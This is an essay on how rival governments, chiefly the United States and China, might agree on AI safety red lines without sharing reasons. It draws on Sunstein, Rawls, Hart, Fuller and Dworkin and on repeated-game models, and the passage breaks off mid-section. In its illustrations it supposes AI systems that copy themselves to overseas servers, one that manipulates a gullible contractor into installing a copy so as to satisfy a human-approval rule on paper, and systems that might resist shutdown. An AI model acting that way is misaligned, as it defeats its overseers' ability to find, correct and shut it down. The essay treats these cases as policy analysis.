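# Agreeing on AI safety rules without agreeing on why

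## What it means to agree on a rule but not on its reasons

Governments, like people, often accept the same rule for different reasons. In November 2026, after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, both governments said that humans must stay in control of artificial intelligence (AI), but they expressed this differently. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The American version of the rule came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and concerned armed force. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent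 also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarises China's account of an earlier meeting, which gave a different reason for working together, to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

Can governments that disagree about the reasons for limiting AI still settle on definite limits, and would they then keep them? Legal scholars would call such an agreement incompletely theorized, meaning that its parties accept a rule or an outcome without agreeing on the theory that justifies it.

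### Sunstein's idea

The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his 1994 Tanner Lectures at Harvard University, he observed that judges disagree about liberty, equality and the purpose of punishment, much as other citizens do. No argument is likely to end those disagreements soon, but judges still have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. Sunstein argued that they mostly leave the deep questions alone and agree only on who wins and on a narrow reason for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) described the same habit as a change of level, in which people who cannot agree on an abstraction turn to something more particular.

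Calling an agreement "incompletely theorized" need not be a criticism, because hardly anyone has completely theorized anything. Doing so requires a general theory of the subject and every step from that theory to a concrete conclusion. People know that hot air rises without knowing the physics, and Sunstein thinks that moral and legal knowledge is often like this too. Someone can be sure that slavery is wrong without having a finished account of why.

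Endangered species law is one of his examples. One supporter of such a law thinks people have obligations to other species or to nature itself. Another thinks rare species help keep ecosystems stable. A third hopes that some obscure plant or animal will one day yield a medicine. All three can support the same statute without having to persuade each other of their reasons. The hope for medicines is closer to an interest than to a moral principle, which makes the example useful for thinking about governments, since they often have both interests and principles.

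He took a more detailed case from the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines for sentences in federal courts. Its seven members had to decide how severely to punish each crime. Some people urged them to follow "just deserts", which meant ranking crimes by how bad they were. But the commissioners' rankings differed, and sentences would keep climbing if one member after another insisted that the crime at hand was worse than those already on the list. Other people urged them to aim at deterrence and choose sentences that were worth their cost. But nobody had evidence showing how much crime small variations in punishment would prevent.

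So the commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the typical or average sentences of the past, giving modest, specific reasons where it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, explained why the commission had not worked everything out rationally: "The short answer to that is: we couldn't." He suggested that doubters rank all crimes, ask friends to do the same, and compare the lists.

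Sunstein values such agreements, partly because they let people who disagree live together with mutual respect, but he cautions that people can agree on what a rule means, or even on adopting it, and the rule can still be bad. He imagines a law that bans anyone under twenty from working, which everybody would understand but which would be neither just nor efficient. The Sentencing Commission's averages may also have carried forward the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges. Similarly, two governments could agree on a clear AI rule that prevents no harm.

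In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) extended the idea from courts to AI policy. They proposed it for use between researchers who worry mostly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers who worry mostly about much more powerful future systems. They thought the approach suited situations in which a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. In their account, a disagreement is intractable if nobody expects an answer in the near term, or if the people involved lack the time and capacity to reason their way to one.

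### Three forms of agreement

An agreement can leave unsettled the theory that justifies it, how it applies to particular cases, or both. Sunstein distinguishes three forms of agreement on this basis, and the difference matters for AI because a government gives up very different things under each.

In an abstract agreement, the parties accept a general principle and leave its application open. People who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. After communism fell, several countries in Eastern Europe adopted constitutions full of broad provisions and then argued about what they required. Similarly, when creating regulatory agencies, American legislators have agreed that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and left the specifics to officials who had not been party to the agreement. The clearest example for AI is the principle that the technology should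 always remain under human control. One government may accept it with missiles in mind and another with chatbots. Someone still has to work out which systems and decisions it covers and how much control is enough.

A mid-level agreement is narrower, but people who accept the rule can still disagree about the reasons for it and about how it applies to particular cases. American lawyers have long known the principle that government may not restrict speech unless the speech creates a clear and present danger. Some defend it because of its good consequences, others because they think people have a right to speak whatever the consequences. They also disagree about whether it would let the government stop a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan. Bessent's rule about military operations leaves room for the same disagreements. It covers one field and one kind of decision, so it is more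 definite than "human control". But a government might want it for fear of an accidental war, or because its leaders do not want to share command with a machine. It is also unsettled whether a cyberattack is a major military operation, or whether an officer is "involved" if he approves in one minute a list of targets that software took all night to compile.

Sunstein is most interested in concrete agreement, in which the parties settle a particular outcome or a low-level rule and leave the general theory open. People can agree that the speed limit is 60 miles an hour, and that the driver Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 provides an AI example. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a plan for a communication channel for AI incidents, and CBS News' *Trump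 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed it. They can open such a channel without agreeing on what makes AI dangerous. They may not even need to agree on what to call it, since the White House said that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI".

Even the incident channel is not fully concrete, since the Chinese list doesn't define an incident. Sunstein's terms allow for this. He uses "low-level" and "abstract" as comparative words, like "big" and "old", so classifying a text takes some judgment. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) later used only two kinds, agreement on abstract formulations and agreement on particular doctrines and practices. The abstract kind helps people make a constitution, and the particular kind helps them live under it. For AI, the middle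 form is worth keeping because a rule like the one on military operations fits neither kind well.

### Terms for agreements between rivals

To help define some other terms, suppose two rival governments agree that no AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without human approval.

This is a red line, meaning a specific AI use, behaviour or capability that the parties say must never occur or be built. "AI should be safe" is not a red line, because it doesn't specify anything that anyone must refrain from. A rationale is the belief or interest that leads a party to accept a rule. One of the two governments might fear loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The other might care more that stray copies would give valuable technology to foreign competitors.

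Suppose a company lets its AI system install copies of itself on rented servers abroad, under a blanket permission that an engineer signed a year ago. It is unclear whether that counts as human approval. This is a hard case, a situation that the words of a rule do not clearly cover, so the parties have to consult the rule's purpose. The government that fears loss of control will ask whether the engineers can still shut down every copy. The government that fears theft will ask who can get into the servers. The two governments may reach the same answer even though they are asking different questions.

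A rule like this might start in track-two dialogue, which consists of unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, who often report back to their governments. Once the rule is in force, each side will want verification, or ways to check that the other is keeping it. Inspectors might visit data centres, for instance, or examine records of what the systems did. A party that no longer wants the rule can choose exit, which means openly withdrawing from the agreement instead of breaking the rule in secret and hoping its rival doesn't find out.

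### Different reasons, distrust and vague wording

When people say that two governments "don't really agree" about AI, they may mean that the governments want a rule for different reasons, that neither expects the other to keep it, or that its wording could mean almost anything. These problems often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies.

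Two governments might fear loss of control in exactly the same way and still refuse to sign an agreement, because each suspects the other of planning to build the forbidden system in secret. Verification might help them much more than another conference on the dangers of AI. The Sentencing Commission had the opposite problem. Nothing in Sunstein's account suggests that its members suspected one another of planning to ignore the guidelines, but they could not agree on what punishment was for, and verification could not have settled that.

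Whether a rule is vague depends on its wording, not on whether its supporters share the same reasons. A speed limit is precise even though drivers may support it for safety, to save fuel or to keep streets quiet. The word "feasible" would be vague in a law even if the legislators shared every aim. The Shenzhen understanding is also vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the rule would work. That criticism would hold even if Trump and Xi wanted the rule for identical reasons.

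Vague words can also hide the lack of a common rule. Suppose one government takes "a human being involved" to mean that a person must order each attack, while the other thinks it is enough for a person to have approved the weapon years earlier. Both could sign the same sentence and still disagree about what it forbids, which is different from wanting the same prohibition for different reasons. Parties can agree on a concrete rule without sharing a theory, but they have to mean roughly the same thing by it.

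One way to tell whether a dispute comes from unclear wording, lack of trust or different reasons for wanting the rule is to imagine offering the parties a more exact definition. If they accept it and stop arguing, the wording was the problem. If they accept it but one of them still asks for inspectors, the problem is trust. If each rejects the other's definition because it would defeat the purpose for which it wanted the rule, their different reasons are causing the dispute over wording. Outsiders can seldom apply this test properly, because governments negotiate in private and one that complains of loose wording may be worried about cheating.

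### What could count as evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether governments with different reasons can agree on red lines for AI and keep them, though each addresses a different part of the question. Legal and philosophical argument can identify what allows judges, who share a bench and a body of precedent, to agree on a rule without agreeing on its reasons. It can also help us examine whether states have anything comparable. Formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of how parties choose when each pursues its own aims, can identify the conditions under which both rivals do better by keeping a rule, but their results apply to real governments only to the extent that their assumptions do.

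Comparing official documents can show what governments say they fear from AI, which may or may not be what motivates them. Declarations from AI summits show what wording many states will sign. Joint statements by scientists from rival countries show how specific a red line can become when the people drafting it do not represent a government.

The US-Chinese record on human control of weapons is a rarer kind of evidence because it lets us follow a single rule from unofficial talks to the statements of two presidents, though it is only one case. The history of arms control is the best evidence of what happens in the decades after states sign an agreement, including verification, cheating and exit. But most of that history concerns weapons, and missiles are much easier to count than AI systems.

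## Whether an argument about judges carries over to states

Sunstein based his argument on courts, and judges work under conditions that mostly don't apply to governments. A judge has to rule on whatever case comes before her. She and her colleagues treat a large body of earlier decisions as settled, and a higher court can correct her if she misreads the law. Two governments negotiating over AI can end talks without an agreement. They have few earlier rulings to work from, and no court can settle their disputes unless both consent.

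### Sunstein's seven reasons

Sunstein gave seven reasons for leaving deep theory out of legal decisions. The most obvious is that it lets people settle a dispute without agreeing on principles, so society doesn't have to reopen its largest disagreements in every lawsuit. Governments also disagree about principles. But judges who can't agree on a theory still have to decide the case, whereas governments may decide nothing. An agreement that leaves out theory is therefore more valuable to governments, because the alternative is often no rule at all, but it is also harder to reach.

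He also thought that a full theory is too much work for busy people of limited ability. This argument carries over well to states, because no foreign ministry will work out before its next summit whether a future AI system could escape human control, and the experts it might ask disagree. But much of the time judges save comes from precedent, since a judge who accepts earlier rulings doesn't have to argue them again. Diplomats drafting the first red lines for AI have little precedent to rely on.

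General theories also tend to be too crude. If judges explained free speech only in terms of democracy, or only in terms of personal autonomy, they would decide some cases badly, because people value speech for several reasons. Governments have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. A defence ministry may want limits on autonomous weapons because it fears an accidental war, while the trade ministry worries about export markets. If two countries had to agree on an official theory of AI risk, it would have to satisfy both ministries in each country.

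Sunstein also thought that judges should respect people's deepest convictions by leaving them alone when they can. For example, he thought that judges who wanted to reaffirm *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision that the Supreme Court has since overruled, should have avoided denying that a fetus is a human being. Diplomats are used to this kind of tact. China and the United States can accept the same limit on AI without Chinese officials endorsing American ideas about liberty or American officials endorsing the Communist Party's ideas about social order. But Sunstein made an exception for convictions that rest on demonstrable errors of fact, which he thought it was right to challenge. This exception matters for AI because governments disagree partly about facts, such as whether a system could resist an attempt to shut it down, and keeping quiet would not be kind to a government that is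 wrong about that.

Sunstein also argued that when a court avoids grand theory, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". The court hasn't ruled out their whole outlook, and they may win next time. Governments get some of this benefit, since each leader can defend the rule at home on their own grounds. But a red line might deprive one country of a capability that its rival already has or doesn't need, and that country may not get a later chance to win.

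Sunstein also wanted to leave room for moral change. American equality law could grow to cover new groups partly because no court had fixed a final theory of equality. AI changes much faster than opinions about equality do, so leaving room to revise AI safety rules looks attractive too. But courts can revise the law when they decide the next case, while states usually have to negotiate an amendment, which any of them can refuse.

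His last reason hardly applies to states. An ambitious theory would force judges to throw out the many old decisions that don't fit it, whereas thin reasoning lets them keep those decisions as fixed points. International law has no comparable system of binding precedent. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, hears a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and under Article 59 of its statute a ruling binds only those states in that one case. Neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. International judges do cite earlier judgments, and trade lawyers have many to draw on, but no similar body of judgments exists for limits on AI.

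On the whole, the reasons for making a thin agreement carry over from courts to states better than the reasons for expecting it to keep working. A court regularly returns to its rules and has the power to interpret them, whereas two governments may sign a rule and not discuss it again until one accuses the other of breaking it.

### Rawls on agreements that survive a shift in power

In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a constitutional democracy could remain stable across generations when its citizens follow different religions and philosophies. He thought that a settlement based only on self-interest or group interest would be a mere modus vivendi, "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". His standard example was a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it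 is not currently in its interest, and each is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. He thought that Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on much the same terms. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith, so toleration would have ended once either side was strong enough to end it.

Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people with different worldviews each find moral grounds in their own worldview for the same political principles. One citizen supports religious liberty because she believes God wants faith to be free. Another supports it because, like Kant or Mill, he values people running their own lives. Neither would abandon the principle if they came to be in the majority, because neither accepted it out of weakness. This is why Rawls thought only an overlapping consensus was stable.

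Rawls's idea resembles Sunstein's, but Sunstein pointed out that Rawls hoped people who disagree about particulars could agree on abstract principles of justice, whereas his own idea was that people can agree on particulars while disagreeing about principles. Rawls was also stricter about people's reasons for agreeing. Sunstein accepted the support of people who back an endangered species law only because they hope it will lead to new medicines, but Rawls would not have based a constitution on support of that kind.

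For AI, Rawls's question about shifting power is more useful than his distinction between morality and interest. One government might want to ban self-copying AI systems because it thinks nobody could stop them once they had spread. That reason is largely self-interested, but it would still hold if the government's own laboratories took the lead. Another government might want the ban because it is behind and needs time, a reason that would disappear if it caught up. So a rival's reason can be reassuring even if it is quite different from one's own, provided it doesn't depend on who is ahead.

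Rawls may also have underrated self-interest. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, an article on his account of prudential reasoning, draws on formal models of democracies that last without an outside enforcer. It argues that a democratic modus vivendi can be robustly stable, even when power changes hands, because self-interested citizens can have good reason to restrain themselves and cooperate. Rawls himself allowed that people who accept a constitution as a truce may come to value it for its own sake. But both arguments concern citizens who share a state. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on international relations, Rawls wrote about "peoples" because he wanted them to have different features from states as traditionally conceived. His peoples limit their demands on one another out of a sense of fairness, which most governments would not assume a rival has.

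### Maritain and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948, seems to be direct evidence that states can agree on rules without agreeing on reasons. People often illustrate this with a story from Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, which Glendon (1998) retells in *Knowing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. A visitor to a meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. Someone replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition no one asks us why".

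Maritain set out the thought more carefully in a speech to UNESCO, which appears in *The Range of Reason* (Jacques Maritain Center). He was convinced that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, and he expected other people to be just as sure of theirs. A Christian and a rationalist would argue about their justifications, and he thought it mattered who was right, but they could still write down common principles of action. He called this "the last refuge of intellectual agreement among men" and thought it was enough to begin a great work.

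The people in Maritain's story were probably not the Declaration's drafters. In his introduction to a 1949 UNESCO volume, he set the story at a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions, and he told it second-hand. A different body, the UN Commission on Human Rights, drafted the Declaration. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, writing in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), describes how little UNESCO and the Commission had to do with each other. In 1947 UNESCO sent a questionnaire on the philosophical basis of human rights to between 150 and 170 people and institutions, and about sixty replied. A committee of experts studied the answers in Paris and sent a report to the Commission, most of whose members had apparently never heard of the survey. At a closed session that December, the members voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to pass the report to their governments or use it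 in the drafting. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, likewise calls Maritain's part in the drafting marginal. Accounts differ on whether he sat on UNESCO's committee. Glendon counts him among its most active members, but Goodale does not list him.

Historians also disagree about what the survey found. Glendon reports that the committee was surprised to receive similar lists of rights from all over the world. Goodale, who collected the replies and some of the refusals from the archives in *Letters to the Contrary*, finds it implausible that they prove human rights are universal. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to take part because he thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. UNESCO had commissioned and paid for the essay on the Soviet view of rights.

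The governments' own actions are better evidence. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the eighteen-member Commission, with Peng-Chun Chang of China as her deputy and Charles Malik of Lebanon as rapporteur. When these three tried to do the drafting alone, other delegates protested, and the group grew to eight. René Cassin, a French jurist, then took charge of the text, building on work by John Humphrey, a Canadian UN official. Every member government could comment. By the time the draft reached the General Assembly, the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin, and Roosevelt recalled that delegates "argued every word". The Assembly adopted the text by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained: the Soviet Union and five other communist states, Saudi Arabia, and South Africa.

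Many people did ask why. Malik and Chang bantered about Thomas Aquinas and Confucius over tea in Roosevelt's apartment. Humphrey later remembered the debates as dominated by "Catholics and communists, with the latter a poor second", according to Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*. But the delegates kept most of this out of the text. They rejected proposals to name God or nature as the source of human rights, and Article 1 simply states that people are born free and equal.

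So states with very different philosophies can adopt a common list. But the Declaration was not a binding treaty, and the drafters' disagreements returned when governments tried to write one. Governments took until 1966 and ended up with two treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second. These are the two governments whose agreement on AI would matter most, and each bound itself only to the half of the list that better suited its own theory.

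UNESCO's philosophers had expected something like this. According to Glendon, they worried less about why people supported each right than about whether people would understand it the same way. Richard McKeon, the American philosopher who wrote the committee's report, predicted that governments would suspect one another of using the Declaration to advance special interests.

### Applying a rule without knowing its purpose

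Some legal philosophers would add that people can't really agree on a rule without agreeing on its purpose, because they need to know what the rule is for to apply it. If they are right, parties who leave out the reasons only postpone their disagreement until the first hard case.

The best-known argument about this comes from a 1958 article by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. An official can apply the rule as it stands to cases in the core, but has to decide those in the penumbra on other grounds, such as what the rule ought to achieve. On Hart's view, then, parties who accept a rule for different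 reasons can still apply it the same way, as long as the cases they face fall in the core.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied the same year that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whether the rule forbids it depends on why the town has the rule. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. A policeman finds a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Taken literally, the law applies to the passenger and not to the man with the pillow, which is surely the reverse of what was intended. Hart later accepted that an obvious or agreed purpose can help to fix what a rule covers, but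 that is little help to parties who have agreed on no purpose.

Fuller's examples are easy to adapt to the imagined ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval. A system might back itself up every night to an overseas data centre, where the copy stays switched off. A government that fears loss of control might not object, but one that fears theft would object strongly. Another system might persuade a gullible contractor to install a copy of it. That system would have technically complied, because a human approved the copy, yet it would have done exactly what the government worried about loss of control feared.

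Ronald Dworkin, another American philosopher of law, took this point furthest. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he argued that judges in hard cases must look for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole, which leads them towards theory. One of his examples was a 1978 Supreme Court case about a dam in Tennessee that threatened the habitat of a small endangered fish, the snail darter. The dam was nearly finished and had cost more than a hundred million dollars. The court blocked its completion, and Congress exempted the dam the next year. Sunstein's three supporters of species protection might well have disagreed about this case. The one who believes in obligations to other species would have stopped the dam. The one hoping for medicines would have asked whether the snail darter was likely to yield any, and the one worried about ecosystems would have needed an ecologist's advice.

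Dworkin answered Sunstein directly in a 1997 lecture, *In Praise of Theory*. He accepted that lawyers usually reason at a modest level of generality. But he argued that a lawyer can always find that the principle she is relying on conflicts with another part of the law, and then she needs a more general principle to resolve the conflict. She can't know in advance how general that principle will have to be, so she can't sensibly promise to keep her reasoning at the modest level.

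International law also requires interpreters to consider purpose. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), they must give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and "in the light of its object and purpose", and take account of what the parties have later agreed and done about its interpretation. If a treaty has official texts in two languages and other methods can't remove a difference between them, Article 33 requires interpreters to consider the object and purpose again. An AI treaty in English and Chinese could easily raise that problem. China is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but treats much of it as customary law. The convention governs only treaties, so it doesn't cover political understandings like the one from Shenzhen. But governments that want a binding agreement can't keep purpose out of it by leaving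 it unstated, because somebody will eventually supply one.

### Precise drafting and standing bodies

Sunstein answers that people can consult a rule's purpose without having a theory. He discussed a man named Smith, who traded a gun for cocaine and faced a thirty-year minimum sentence for "using" a firearm in a drug deal. The Supreme Court majority thought bartering with a gun was relevantly similar to using it as a weapon, because either way the gun ends up among criminals and puts lives at risk. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, partly because Smith hadn't threatened to shoot anyone. Neither side needed a philosophy of punishment. Similarly, Fuller's policeman only has to know that the town doesn't want people using the station as a bedroom.

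This works for treaties up to a point. Article 31 refers to the purpose of the treaty, which needn't match either government's private motives. Two rivals could write a modest purpose into the preamble of a ban on self-copying, for instance that operators should always be able to find and shut down every copy. Cassin did something similar in the Universal Declaration. Glendon explains that he put premises and principles in the preamble and the first two articles to guide readers through the specific rights that follow. But low-level reasoning didn't make the judges in Smith's case agree. The majority decided the case, which can't happen when two governments disagree.

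Negotiators can also draft more precisely and settle the foreseeable hard cases before anyone signs. They could define a copy, list the backups they will allow and specify who has to approve the rest. Their different reasons will come up as they do this, but that is better than having them come up during a crisis. Precise rules always misfire somewhere, and Sunstein thought this was often worth accepting. For example, American police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Some confessions are involuntary even after the warning and some are voluntary without it, so the rule doesn't match the best account of "voluntary". But courts can administer it, and they might do much worse with a subtler test. A precise AI rule would likewise forbid some harmless backups and permit some worrying ones. The greater danger is that it would go out of date, since engineers may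 build systems its drafters never thought of.

That is an argument for a permanent commission in which the parties take up new cases one at a time. It could work by analogy, as Sunstein's judges do. After allowing one kind of backup, its members would ask whether the next kind differs in any way that matters, and they would gradually acquire the fixed points that states now lack. The commission would still depend on its members' consent, since either side could block or ignore a decision. Even so, a government could ask it about an ambiguous case before calling the case a violation.

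Fuller and Dworkin argue persuasively that people applying a rule eventually have to consider the reasons for it. Rival governments need a common purpose narrow enough to write down, and some way of deciding cases when even that purpose is unclear, but not necessarily a common theory of AI risk.

### From courts to AI policy

Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a friendlier dispute in AI policy, between near-term and long-term researchers. These groups compete for policymakers' attention, but neither is likely to build a banned weapon in secret. Stix and Maas thought the two could campaign together on military AI, disinformation, manipulation of citizens, and norms for publishing risky research. For example, two researchers might both ask for more caution in publishing, one because they worry about criminals and the other because they worry about the eventual open release of far more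 powerful systems.

Stix and Maas's two conditions, an intractable disagreement and an urgent shared problem, are harder to establish between rival states. The United States and China won't settle their political differences soon, but better evidence might settle some of their disagreements about what AI systems can do. Urgency is also a matter of opinion, as they admitted, and a government that thinks it is winning may see no need to hurry.

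The first of three limits they also identified is that these agreements can be brittle. The parties have never examined their disagreement properly, so they don't know which future question will break the deal. When a deal among researchers breaks, the result is a failed campaign and some angry articles, but a government might restart a weapons programme.

The second limit is that such an agreement is a stopgap. It suits an emergency, but people eventually need to return to the deeper questions. Stix and Maas worried that a hasty agreement on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy. Researchers can continue that conversation at the next conference, but talks between governments may stop for years over something unrelated to AI.

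Finally, a carelessly drafted agreement may end up as a set of vague principles. Stix and Maas contrasted a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme that names its safety tests, with the statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which commits nobody to anything in particular. They called such a vague agreement the worst of both worlds because it discourages open argument about principles without producing a concrete policy. The temptation to settle for one is probably stronger for diplomats than for judges, because diplomats can sign a vague sentence and let each government announce a success.

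Other writers had already applied related ideas across cultures. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues looked at East Asia's relations with Europe and North America. They argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, rather than fundamental disagreement, undermines trust, and that people can sometimes agree on practical questions while disagreeing about abstract values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel took up Rawls's version in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), asking which principles AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. Gabriel suggested human rights as one possible object of a global overlapping consensus, since thinkers have defended them from Western, Islamic, African and Confucian starting points.

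This work is closer to the problem of rival states than a dispute among researchers is. Translation, exchanges and patient conversation should help a great deal if the main obstacle is misunderstanding, but much less if it is distrust.

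## Models of when rivals keep an agreement they want for different reasons

Economists often study distrust between rivals through a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed to hold back on developing some dangerous kind of AI, and each can either keep the agreement or race in secret. A state's payoff is T ("temptation") if it races while the other holds back, R ("reward") if both hold back, P ("punishment") if both race, and S (the "sucker's payoff") if it holds back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If the states play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

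Playing every year changes this, because each state can make its future restraint depend on what the other does now. Suppose both hold back until one catches the other racing, and then both race for ever. Let w be the weight a state puts on the future, so that w = 0.6 means a payoff next year counts for 60% of the same payoff today. A state that keeps the rule gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − w) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and P every year after that, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Keeping the rule is at least as good as cheating when

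w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating for a year. The bottom is how far its payoff falls once the other side responds. The two states don't need to have the same payoffs or the same reasons for them.

For example, state A expects a race to end in war, so it values mutual racing at 0. State B thinks a race would cause serious accidents but probably not a war, and it sees more to gain from a lead than state A does.

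| | T | R | P | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| State B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| State B, after good news about safety | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

Both states weigh the future at 0.6, so both keep the rule. For B, keeping it is worth 7.5 and cheating is worth 6.5. Then B's scientists report that new safety methods work well, and B decides that a race would be less dangerous than it thought. Its P rises to 2, cheating is now worth 8, and B defects. A still wants the rule, because the report was about accidents and A fears war, but B's defection leaves it in the race it wanted to avoid.

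The game models states' payoffs but not their reasons for signing. Yet a state's reasons determine which news will change its payoffs, so two states that sign for different reasons can react differently to the same event.

The other payoffs can change too. In the example, B would also defect if P stayed at 1 but the prize for cheating rose from 5 to 7. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They described a "type shift" problem, in which a government's preferences change because new people take office or because the same people want more as they gain power, and a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks severe today looks trivial to a state once AI has made it much stronger.

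The formula assumes that a state learns of cheating within a year. If it takes two years, the cheating state gets T twice, and w squared has to reach the threshold. If w is 0.6, its square is 0.36, which is enough for A but not for B, even before B hears the good news. If detection takes three years, A cheats as well. The state with the weaker reason for keeping the rule therefore has to be inspected more quickly.

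*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises what economists call the folk theorem, that repeated play can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating well enough. But they may still not cooperate, because if each state expects the other to race every year, racing is each one's best reply, however patient they are.

Some rivals may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. Two players who cut corners do better each round than two who are careful, a pattern known as Deadlock, and on these payoffs alone no amount of patience would make them hold back. The risk that builds up over the whole race creates the dilemma. Two players who are always careful end with 59 points each, while two who never are end with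 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Care is therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. A government that put the risk at 5% would be playing a different game from one that put it at 30%, and would have no use for an agreement.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that China and Russia don't want stability as the United States defines it, and that these opposing objectives make meaningful arms control impossible. That would be right if either country preferred an open race to mutual restraint, but opposing objectives don't always imply that preference. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have opposing objectives, since each would like to exploit the other, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Similarly, a government that wants to overturn the existing order may still prefer to avoid an AI catastrophe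 while doing so.

### How long separate reasons last

A second calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how different reasons affect how long an agreement lasts. Suppose each reason has a 10% chance each year of lapsing for good, and a party leaves once it has no reason left. A single reason then has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of surviving five years.

If both parties rely on one shared rationale, the rule also has a 59% chance of surviving five years. If each relies on a different one, both rationales have to survive, and the chance falls to 35%. If each party has two rationales of its own, either of which is enough to keep it in the agreement, each party has an 83% chance of staying and the rule has a 69% chance of surviving. Relying on different rationales therefore makes an agreement less likely to last, but giving each party a second sufficient rationale more than offsets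 this.

Some historical evidence suggests that it helps to have more than one reason to keep an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms limits served several purposes, even though nobody had settled what arms control was for. Similarly, a government whose defence and trade ministries are both worried may stay in an AI agreement after one of them loses interest.

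These figures assume that reasons lapse independently, which real ones often won't. If they all lapsed together, all three arrangements would have the same 59% chance. A link between the two parties' reasons helps the agreement, because the parties then tend to stay or leave together. But when one party has two reasons, a link between them weakens the agreement, because the second tends to lapse along with the first. For example, a government might want a pause both to prevent accidents and to calm public fear of accidents, and a few years without accidents could remove both reasons.

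When states have separate reasons for a rule, its chance of survival can also be lower than 35%. Suppose one state wants a pause to protect its lead and the other wants a pause so that it can catch up. Whichever way the gap moves, one of them is likely to lose its reason to support the pause. In the extreme case, where the two reasons never lapse in the same five years, the rule's chance of survival is only 18%.

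The 59% for the shared rationale depends on the assumption that both governments would drop it at the same moment. But two governments that fear the same thing may rely on different experts, who reach different conclusions at different times. Their shared reason is then more like two separate ones. This is an argument for joint research and shared evidence, even between governments that already say the same things about risk.

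### Inspections that reveal too much

Cheating benefits a state when nobody notices it, so the obvious remedy is inspection. Even so, states rarely agree to limit their arms. To explain why, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models bargaining between a state that could arm and a state that wants to stop it. It finds that a deal needs enough transparency for the second state to catch cheating, and enough security that inspections don't give the second state a military advantage worth exploiting.

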